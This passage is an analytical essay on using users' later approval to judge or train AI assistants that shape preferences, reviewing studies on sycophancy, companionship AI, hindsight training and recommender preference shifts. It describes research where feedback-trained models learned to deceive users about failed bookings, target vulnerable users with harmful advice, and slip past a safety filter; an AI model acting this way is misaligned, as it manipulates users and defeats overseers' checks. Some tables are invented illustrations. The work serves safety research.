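The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the instructions probably favored cases where the user approved, much as they favored regret in the other cases. One sign that a user had adopted a false belief was a remark such as "thanks for opening my eyes", and someone who writes that is likely to click thumbs-up. Users who adopted a false belief without saying so would be missing. Many users also came wanting the assistant to confirm a suspicion, so it may have strengthened their beliefs rather than created them.

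The dates of the conversations could also explain part of the difference. The share of positive ratings for all conversations rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025. Conversations with potential for distortion became more common over the same period, so they come disproportionately from later months, when ratings were higher overall.

Users gave their thumbs ratings before leaving the conversation, although some conversations ran to hundreds of messages. Nobody contacted them a month later, when a friend or a doctor might have changed their minds. The ratings also measured satisfaction with a conversation, not approval of a new preference. People may well be more reliable about their own preferences than these users were about surveillance. But if approval can survive a mistake about surveillance, which outsiders can check, it can presumably also survive a distorted preference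 that nobody can check against the facts.

### Flattery and willingness to make up

The Claude data can't show how the same users would have rated a more candid reply. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* with an experiment in which people talked to an AI system about real conflicts they had with others. Some used a sycophantic system, which tends to agree with users and flatter them, and others used a less agreeable one.

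| Participant's rating | Effect of the sycophantic system, in points on the rating scale |
|---|---|
| Conviction of having been right | +1.06 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.51 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.38 |
| Likelihood of using the system again | +0.51 |
| Trust in the system's performance | +0.30 |
| Trust in the system on moral matters | +0.31 |

These estimates take account of differences in the participants' personalities, backgrounds and attitudes to AI. It is unlikely that the people who received flattery just happened to have been treated worse by their friends and colleagues. The more plausible explanation is that agreement made people surer of themselves, whatever they had done. (The less agreeable system might have made some of them too hard on themselves, in which case part of the difference would be harmless.)

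The replies that made people less willing to make up with the other person also made them think better of the system, which is a serious problem for after-the-fact endorsement. Suppose Ben asks whether he was wrong to snap at a colleague, and the assistant tells him that he was only setting a boundary. He decides not to apologise. If a researcher then asks whether the advice was good, he will say yes because he believes he was in the right, but the assistant made him more confident of that.

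Cheng and colleagues asked participants how good the replies were, whether they trusted the AI and whether they would use it again, which all measure satisfaction. Willingness to repair a relationship is closer to a preference, but it may have fallen only because people changed their minds about who was to blame. Ben might still want to be on good terms with anyone who hadn't wronged him. To find out whether he endorses the change, we would have to ask him whether he is glad to be less forgiving, preferably after he has heard his colleague's side.

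### Wanting more while liking less

People can become more critical of an AI after using it for a month. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* found that people grew more attached to relationship-seeking AI as its appeal declined. For this trial, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults and randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the same language model, whose internal workings had been adjusted to make it warmer or more distant. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or UK policy.

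After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions about 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had fallen to 4 points, partly because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and partly because they grew to like the relationship-avoiding ones. Throughout the month, they found the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than the others.

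Continued exposure didn't simply make people fonder of whatever they were using, though the studies of flattery and false belief might lead one to fear that it would. Later ratings can therefore reveal what early ones miss. If the developer had asked only on the first day, it would have overestimated how much people would go on enjoying the warmer style.

Participants' expectations about their future behavior moved in the opposite direction. At the end of the month, they rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship, from "I will never do this" to "I will certainly do this". Those who had used relationship-seeking versions gave ratings about 6 points higher than those who had used relationship-avoiding ones, after the researchers adjusted for their initial ratings. Discussing personal matters instead of policy raised the ratings by 7.5 points. In a separate study of 1,506 people who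 had only one conversation, the researchers found no clear effect of either kind a month later.

The same person can therefore rate an experience lower than before and still expect to want more of it. Kirk and colleagues compared changes in each participant's enjoyment with changes in how sad they felt when the week's conversations ended. Both increased for 45.2% of participants, which looks like ordinary growing fondness. But 23.0% became sadder about stopping while enjoying the conversations less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 11 people who discuss personal matters with a relationship-seeking AI, one additional person will show this pattern.

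If Ben were in that 23%, he might say he was glad only because the thought of stopping upsets him. It would be more revealing to ask him each week how much he had enjoyed the conversations and how he would feel if they ended.

The trial also provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's approval of the AI. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month. Relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on these measures. People who discussed personal matters ended with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers think this may be because the policy conversations were beneficial, not because the personal ones did direct harm.

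The question about future companionship is the closest any of these AI studies comes to measuring a changed preference, but participants were predicting their own behaviour, not ranking an AI system against a friend. The main measures also didn't cover whether participants welcomed their greater interest in AI companionship. Some may have been pleased to find a new source of comfort, while others, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, may have wished they didn't want it.

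### How often people change their answers anyway

Suppose Ben says in January that he is glad and in February that he isn't. He may have come to see the assistant's influence more clearly, or his answers may just vary from day to day. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people's answers change when nobody is trying to influence them.

Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, in a varying order and layout so that people wouldn't recognise them. The main results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

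For each repeated pair, the researchers calculated how consistently a participant answered:

$$\text{stability}=\frac{\text{times the participant gave their more frequent answer}}{\text{times the participant saw the pair}}$$

If Ana saw a pair ten times and chose the same patient eight times, her stability would be 0.8. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were less consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. People who took longer to decide were also slightly less consistent, so giving Ben more time to think wouldn't necessarily make his verdict more stable.

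Keswani and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature in each session. The estimates tended to differ more when the sessions were further apart, although the link was weak. Many of the more consistent participants gradually based their choices on fewer features. They might have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, or working out what mattered to them.

The researchers call a change legitimate if it comes from a person's judgment developing through experience and reflection. An AI system that learns from people's choices should follow these changes but ignore those caused by tiredness or lapses of attention. They conclude that a system can't distinguish the two kinds from choices alone, even with several sessions of data, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

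This use of "legitimate" separates reflection from noise but doesn't cover pressure from someone else. If an assistant had spent the two weeks persuading Ana that people with criminal records deserve less help, her choices might have changed steadily and she could have given clear reasons for them, but neither would show that the influence was acceptable.

The results are more useful as a warning about surveys of endorsement. Suppose 1,000 users say they are glad of how they have changed, and 10% of such answers reverse by chance. About 100 users would say the opposite at the next interview without having changed their minds, and a developer could mistake this for delayed regret. The rate may well be lower for questions about people's own lives, since most people have thought more about their friendships than about how to allocate kidneys. Researchers could measure it by asking the same question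 twice within a few days.

### Asking again after a break

Another way to get a better judgment from users is to remove the influence for a while before asking them about it. The best-known experiment of this kind concerns an older technology. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, and compared them with users who kept using Facebook.

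The people who left Facebook spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarised and they reported greater wellbeing. After the experiment, when they were free to use Facebook again, they used it less than the comparison group. They also placed a lower monetary value on access to it, which suggests that what people say they want from a service depends partly on whether they are using it.

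It is less clear which valuation we should trust. Some users may have found that they missed Facebook less than they expected, which would correct a false belief. Others may have replaced one habit with another, in which case the break itself influenced their preferences. Someone who has just spent four weeks away from Facebook is therefore not obviously a neutral judge of its value.

A break from an AI assistant would raise further problems. Ben could stop using it for a month and still believe what it had told him about his friends. If they had given up on him by then, he would be comparing the assistant with being alone, and might conclude that he had been right to prefer the assistant. He might also be miserable in the first week and relieved by the fourth, so researchers would need to ask him several times. However, some influence may wear off by itself, as did most of the attitude change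 that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

### A direct test of the endorsement criterion

The studies differ in whose judgment they collected and when, but none of their main measures records how people judged a preference change that the researchers had caused and measured.

| Study | Who answered, and when | What the answers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude users, during the conversation they were rating | Satisfaction |
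| Cheng and colleagues | People who had just discussed a conflict with an AI system | Satisfaction, and willingness to make up |
| *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* | Users, after each conversation, each week and after four weeks | Enjoyment, attachment and expected future use |
| Keswani and colleagues | People under no deliberate influence, over as long as two weeks | Moral preferences, but not approval of changes in them |
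| Allcott and colleagues | Facebook users, after four weeks away | Wellbeing, and the value of access |

Researchers could test the criterion directly by creating good and bad influence themselves, so that they would know which was which without asking the users. They might recruit 3,000 adults who would be equally happy to take up drawing or a musical instrument, and give each of them an AI assistant for three months. For 1,000 people, the assistant would say openly that it hoped to interest them in drawing, give honest reasons and drop the subject if asked. For another 1,000, it would pursue the same aim covertly, by exaggerating their talent and making them feel guilty when they missed a day. For the remaining 1,000, it would never raise the subject, and this group would serve as the inaction baseline.

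Participants would have to agree in advance that they might encounter hidden persuasion. They would also rank drawing against other activities, ideally by choosing between real vouchers for lessons. They would say whether they would welcome a new passion for drawing and what kinds of persuasion they would accept. This would record their judgment before the assistant could affect it. Asking the same questions again a few days later would show how much the answers vary by chance.

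After three months, the researchers would correct participants' false beliefs, for instance by having an art teacher give an honest opinion of their drawings. Participants would then repeat the ranking, and anyone who still ranked drawing higher would probably have come to want it more for its own sake. A human interviewer would ask whether they were glad of the new preference and, separately, whether they accepted how it had come about. The interviewer would repeat both questions after a month without the assistant, and again after participants had read their conversations and the assistant's instructions. People in the open group would need to read an equally detailed record, because reading three months of one's own messages could be unsettling in itself. Some participants should answer only at the end, in case people stand by an earlier answer just to seem consistent.

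Here are some invented results for the question about whether people accept how their preference came about:

| When the interviewer asks | Approval after open influence | Approval after covert influence |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the three months | 88% | 88% |
| After a month without the assistant | 86% | 79% |
| After reading the record | 84% | 42% |

With these numbers, approval at the end of the three months would not help show whether the assistant had influenced people openly or covertly. After people had read the record, approval would be twice as common in the open group (84% against 42%), so one person's approval would double the odds that the influence had been open. Disapproval would be more informative, because it would occur in 16% of the open group and 58% of the covert group, cutting those odds to just over a quarter of what they were. A result like this would support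 treating informed endorsement as close to a necessary condition for legitimacy, but not as a sufficient one. If approval were equally common in both groups even after people had read the record, it would be useless for detecting this kind of manipulation.

The researchers would have to follow up everyone they recruited, because people who regretted the experience might drop out and those most attached to the assistant might refuse to spend the month without it. They should also report results for each whole group as well as for the people who came to love drawing, since flattery and honest argument may win over different kinds of people.

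The experiment would test whether endorsement is a sign of legitimacy, but only for people who agree that flattery and guilt are improper ways to change someone's preferences. It wouldn't show whether drawing had made anyone's life better. A new hobby is also a much smaller change than Ben's, and it would be wrong to assign people to an assistant designed to distance them from their friends. For cases like his, researchers could offer to pay a random selection of heavy users to stop using their assistant for a month, and show them a record of how it had influenced them. Researchers could then compare their answers with those of similar users who had carried on as before, but they still wouldn't know what either group would have wanted if they had never used an assistant.

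## Using later approval as a training reward

A developer who asks Ben in December whether he is glad of his year with the assistant learns something about Ben. If the developer then trains the assistant on such answers, its behaviour will shift towards whatever makes people more likely to say yes. This could be better than training on return visits or mid-conversation ratings, because by December Ben has lived with the consequences. But the assistant has also had a year to influence him.

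### From a survey answer to a changed model

The procedure would have four steps:

1. Choose some users, for example 1,000 people who open accounts in January, and keep their conversations.
2. Ask each of them three months later whether they are glad of how their preferences have changed, and record a yes as 1 and a no as 0.
3. Decide which of the assistant's responses deserve credit or blame for each answer.
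4. Adjust the model so that it gives the credited responses more often, release the new version and start again.

The simplest way to carry out the last two steps is to give every response in a user's history the same credit:

$$\Delta w \propto (R-b)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_w \log \pi_w(y_i\mid x_i)$$

$w$ stands for the model's internal settings and $\Delta w$ for the change to them. $R$ is the user's answer, $b$ is the average answer, and $\pi_w(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y_i$ to message $x_i$. If 90% of users say yes, $b$ is 0.9. When Ben says yes, training makes every response he received slightly more likely, with a weight of 0.1, while another user's no makes every response she received less likely, with a weight of 0.9.

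Choosing users by sampling conversations overrepresents frequent users. Ben, who talks to the assistant every evening, would be thirty times as likely to be chosen as someone who uses it once a month. The developer can avoid this by sampling from January's new accounts instead.

Assigning credit to individual responses is harder. Suppose Ben received 2,000 responses, and one of them, in March, talked him out of ringing a friend. The formula treats it the same as the other 1,999. The irrelevant responses should average out across enough users, but the number needed can be very large. If a certain kind of advice raises approval from 90% to 91%, the developer needs about 13,500 users who received it and as many who didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A habit that runs through the whole three months, such as flattery, might raise approval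 from 80% to 90%, which would take only about 200 users in each group to detect. Training is therefore likely to pick up on the assistant's general manner long before it picks up on a good piece of advice.

The answers also arrive late. If the developer releases a new model every month, some of the answers it collects in April will be about versions it has already replaced.

Because surveys are slow and expensive, a developer would probably question a few users and train a second model to predict what the rest would say. Recommender systems already use this approach. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) calls it a reasonable alternative when a platform lacks direct answers from most users. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes using survey data to predict how well a video fits someone's interests, and reports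 that this improved retention. *Retentive Relevance* describes a survey measure of people's intentions that predicts whether they return the next day better than engagement does. Retention may be a reasonable way to check a video recommender, but it is a poor way to check a prediction of endorsement, because Ben and the user who wishes he could stop both come back.

### The users who have left

Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 users have quit by the time the survey goes out. The other 600 all answer, and 540 of them approve. The developer can truthfully report 90% approval, but only 54% of the people who began are known to approve. If everyone who quit would also have approved, the true figure is 94%.

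The missing answers also affect training. Sixty of the remaining users disapprove. If a new version of the assistant annoyed fifty of them so much that they quit, approval would rise to 540 out of 550, or 98%, although nobody would be happier. This is because the formula leaves out users who quit but counts a remaining user's complaint against every response she received. Training therefore favours versions that lose their critics, even if the assistant has no plan to get rid of them.

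Counting everyone who left as disapproving would also be a mistake, because some people quit once the assistant has taught them what they came to learn. The rule would penalise an assistant for teaching well. It would be better to track down a random sample of those who left and pay them to answer. If 50 of the 400 replied and 20 approved, the developer could roughly estimate overall approval at 70%.

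### Three policies and three ways to score them

Even if everybody answers, the score depends on which self the developer asks. An assistant whose users bring it their quarrels could follow different policies, which in machine learning are a system's ways of choosing what to do. Under a teaching policy, it helps users work out what they want to say and encourages them to handle the next quarrel themselves. Under a dependence policy, it writes every message for them and keeps them company afterwards. A third policy introduces people to interests they never asked about, as happened with Ana and statistics.

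In this invented example, the developer gives new users in January an accurate description of a typical year under each policy and asks whether they would accept it. The developer then assigns 1,000 people to each policy and asks them in December whether they are glad about how they have changed.

| Policy | Later selves who approve | Earlier selves who approve | Users whose earlier and later selves both approve |
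|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Dependence | 92% | 15% | 13% |
| New interests | 90% | 30% | 28% |

If the reward depends on the judgment of users' later selves, the dependence policy scores higher. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of objective "final reward" and warns that it gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people, since it ignores what they wanted before. If the reward depends on the judgment of their earlier selves, the teaching policy scores much higher, but the assistant has little reason to introduce anyone to statistics.

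Requiring both selves to approve prevents the dependence policy from scoring above 15%, however good the assistant becomes at pleasing people in December, because only 15% of users accepted that policy in January. But the same rule limits the new interests policy to 30%. The developer could raise that limit by asking users about the process instead of the result. Many people who don't want to spend their evenings on sampling bias would accept an assistant that openly suggested new subjects and dropped them on request.

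These limits hold only if the January description stays accurate, which it may not after several rounds of training, and if the developer keeps the original answers. If the developer asked Ben for his preferences again every few months and treated the latest answers as those of his earlier self, each change would become part of the standard for judging the next. In the same paper, Carroll and colleagues note that periodic retraining may therefore not free a person from influence, since he may say that he wants to stay as he is.

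### When hindsight supplies a fact

Later judgments are most helpful when the user has learned something in the meantime. Suppose an assistant tells Ana that a television has a very sharp 8K picture when it doesn't. She gives the conversation five stars but regrets it when the television arrives.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied how to train a model in situations like this. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards a model for responses that people rate highly. People who rate a response before they know its outcome have to predict that outcome, and the response itself has shaped their prediction. The alternative is to simulate what happens next and show the evaluator the result before asking for a rating.

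The researchers tried this with chatbots that advised customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot could see details of three options that the customer couldn't. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the feedback. The researchers also scored each decision independently of anyone's satisfaction:

- Choosing nothing scored 0.
- Choosing an option without the required feature scored −1.
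- Any other choice scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid.

In the shopping task, one model trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.97 for satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' decisions scored −0.71. Training with hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the decision score to 0.18. The simulated outcomes didn't have to be very accurate. When the researchers used the small chatbot's own model to produce them, the decisions still scored 0.12.

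They then had 200 people shop with the help of chatbots trained in these two ways. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, and those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the item.

| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
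| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned items | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. The second ratings showed the difference between the two. But the median session lasted about five minutes, so raters gave their "later" ratings only moments after the first, having learned one more fact.

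Liang and colleagues also show an example where the method failed. A simulated customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight said that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the expensive one. Its racks were adjustable and she never learned about the cheaper model, so she had no reason to complain in hindsight. Similarly, Ben knows in December how his year with the assistant turned out, but not how it would have gone if he had kept going to the pub.

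### When the user's standards have changed

We can see why hindsight works for televisions, and where it may stop working, by writing a user's rating in a simplified form:

$$\text{rating}=U(\tau;\theta)$$

Here $\tau$ is what happens to the user, $\theta$ is the user's preferences, and $U$ is how good the outcome is according to them. Before the television arrives, Ana has to guess $\tau$, and the assistant can make her guess too optimistic. Hindsight replaces her guess with an outcome from a simulator that doesn't see the conversation, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

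But Liang and colleagues assume that $\theta$ stays the same. If the assistant changes what the user wants, her later rating is $U(\tau;\theta_{\text{later}})$, and the assistant can raise it by influencing $\theta_{\text{later}}$. Suppose the assistant never lied about the television, but spent a month persuading Ana that only show-offs care about a sharp picture. She would buy an ordinary set, know exactly what she had bought and give the assistant five stars again. Collecting her rating in hindsight wouldn't correct this, because she isn't mistaken about any fact.

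This also affects how long a developer should wait. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees $N$ further steps of the outcome, the resulting comparison between two policies differs from the ideal one by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and $\bar r-\underline r$ is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in one step. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the gap is 1, the limit falls from 9 with no further steps to about 0.05 with fifty. So waiting helps as long as preferences stay fixed. If a step is a week and the assistant is changing what Ben wants, waiting fifty weeks also gives it fifty weeks in which to change him.

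### Learning whom to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from training directly on users' approval. They started with a small Llama model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, they trained it towards the conversations with the best feedback and away from those with the worst. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging simulated users to take drugs or steal if they seemed to want encouragement. In another task, when a booking system failed, it told customers their booking had succeeded.

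The researchers then made only a small minority of the simulated users likely to reward harmful advice. Even when this group was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave bad advice almost only to them. It could do this even if the descriptions didn't call them gullible. Social isolation was one of the problems users brought to the model, so an assistant that behaves well with nearly everyone else could give quite different advice to a user like Ben. An average approval score would hide the difference, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed it too.

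One of the tasks resembles after-the-fact endorsement. Users asked whether they should try something risky, such as gambling. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the model learned to play down the dangers to get more of them to try it. The feedback came after the outcome, as in hindsight training, but here the outcome made people more approving. Williams and colleagues admit that the set-up is unrealistic, since gambling doesn't please everyone who tries it. The task still shows how later approval can reward bad advice when the advice leads people to something they enjoy.

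They also tried to prevent the harm. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training material. Having another language model veto harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them often helped. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying but began to avoid complaints by discouraging people from booking at all, which was harder to notice. It might ask, for instance, whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

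The researchers tested 2024 models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the results don't show how often current assistants behave this way. The users were simulated, although the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues later studied suggest that real people also reward some replies that mislead them. The researchers also didn't show that the model changed anyone's values. They chose the term "feedback gaming" because their model seemed to exploit weaknesses in how people give feedback, without changing the people more deeply. Most of the training covered one or two exchanges. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harm didn't clearly increase. The work leaves open how a model would behave if it were trained on approval given months later.

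### Penalising changes in preference

A developer could instead lower the reward when the system changes what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They first trained a model on records of what a recommender had shown people and what those people chose. The model learned to estimate people's preferences and predict how they would develop under a different recommender. A developer could therefore estimate a recommender's effect on preferences before anyone uses it.

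They then trained recommenders to do well by three standards at once:

$$\hat r(u_t)+\hat r(u_0)+\hat r(u_t^{\text{random}})$$

Each term measures how well the recommended items match a set of preferences. The first uses the person's preferences at the time, which the recommender may have changed. The second uses the preferences they started with. The third uses the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random items, as an approximation to having no recommender. A recommender that changes people's preferences a lot may score well on the first term but will probably score badly on the other two.

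The researchers designed the simulation so that people with certain preferences chose more predictably, which made them easier to satisfy. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement moved almost everyone towards those preferences.

| Preferences used for scoring | Trained on engagement alone | Trained on all three terms |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user has at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the user started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
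| Those the user would have had with random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Users surveyed after their preferences had changed would favour the first recommender, which gave them more of what they had come to want. Judged by what they wanted at the start, it was about as good as nothing. The second recommender had a better total partly because it was trained on that total. Its engagement score was about 30% lower, which gives some idea of how much engagement a company might have to give up. The result also held when the recommender trained only against the learned model of the users and the researchers then scored it with the users' true preferences. The totals were 3.36 without the extra terms and 15.52 with them.

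The drawback is that the penalty depends only on how far people's preferences move, not on how or why. It would discourage both Ana's love of statistics and Ben's withdrawal from his friends. Carroll and colleagues accept that it will penalise some harmless changes, and describe their standards as a cautious first attempt. They also had to assume how people choose between items given their preferences, which is hard to know for real users. Random recommendations also have no obvious equivalent for a chatbot, since having an assistant send Ben random sentences wouldn't show how his friendships would have developed.

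### Safeguards for using later approval

For a chatbot, people without the assistant could provide the baseline. A developer could make a random group of new users wait six months for access and measure what they want in the meantime. If 45% of those with the assistant came to prefer its company to their friends', and 20% of those without it came to prefer evenings alone, the developer would know that the assistant had a large effect. But subtracting the comparison group's approval rate wouldn't correct the reward, because taking the same number from every policy's score doesn't change which policy scores highest.

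The comparison group would be more useful as judges. Its members began with much the same preferences as the other users, and the assistant hasn't influenced them. With Ben's permission, the developer could show twenty of them an accurate, anonymous record of his year and ask whether they would accept the same treatment. They could answer as his earlier self might have, but knowing how the year went. The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes something similar for recommender systems: small groups of users deliberate at length about what has long-term value, and the platform applies their conclusions more widely. If an assistant may have changed its users, the group should include people who have never used it.

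Outside judges are also harder for a model to target. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it, but may know a great deal about the user. The model can still learn what impresses people in general. The judges could also be too conservative, since someone who has never studied statistics may struggle to see why Ana is so pleased. So it would help to ask the judges about the assistant's conduct, such as whether it answered honestly when Ana said she was bored, and to let her judge the appeal of the subject.

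A pause before the survey would let some of the immediate attachment fade. This is sensible in research, but in training, a developer who rewards only approval that survives a month without the assistant is rewarding changes that last at least a month. Training would no longer reward fleeting enthusiasm, but it would still reward lasting dependence or a deeply rooted dislike of one's old friends. A pause therefore works better as part of a final check than as part of the reward.

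The same is true of endorsement in general. A developer could train the assistant on other goals and use later approval only as a veto. Those goals could include how well Ana solves new problems without help and whether Ben can write the next difficult message himself. Before release, the developer would show a random sample of test users, including those who had quit, how the assistant had influenced them. If many of them objected, the developer would withhold that version. The assistant would gain nothing from raising approval above the level it needed to pass.

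The threshold for the veto can be too strict or too lenient. Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider a very strict rule under which every set of preferences a person could come to have must judge the system at least as good as inaction, and they find that sometimes only inaction passes. A developer would probably have to tolerate some objections and investigate the reasons for them, especially if they came mainly from one group. An overall limit of 10% on objections would never catch an assistant that mistreated 2% of its users.

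A veto can also fail if the model or the developer optimises to pass it. Williams and colleagues applied their filter during training, and the model learned to get past it. A check before release is safer if its results never enter the training data, but a developer can still search for a version that passes. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the developer tests twenty bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To reduce this risk, the developer could let an outside organisation hold the survey answers, test each version on new users and cap the number of attempts in advance.
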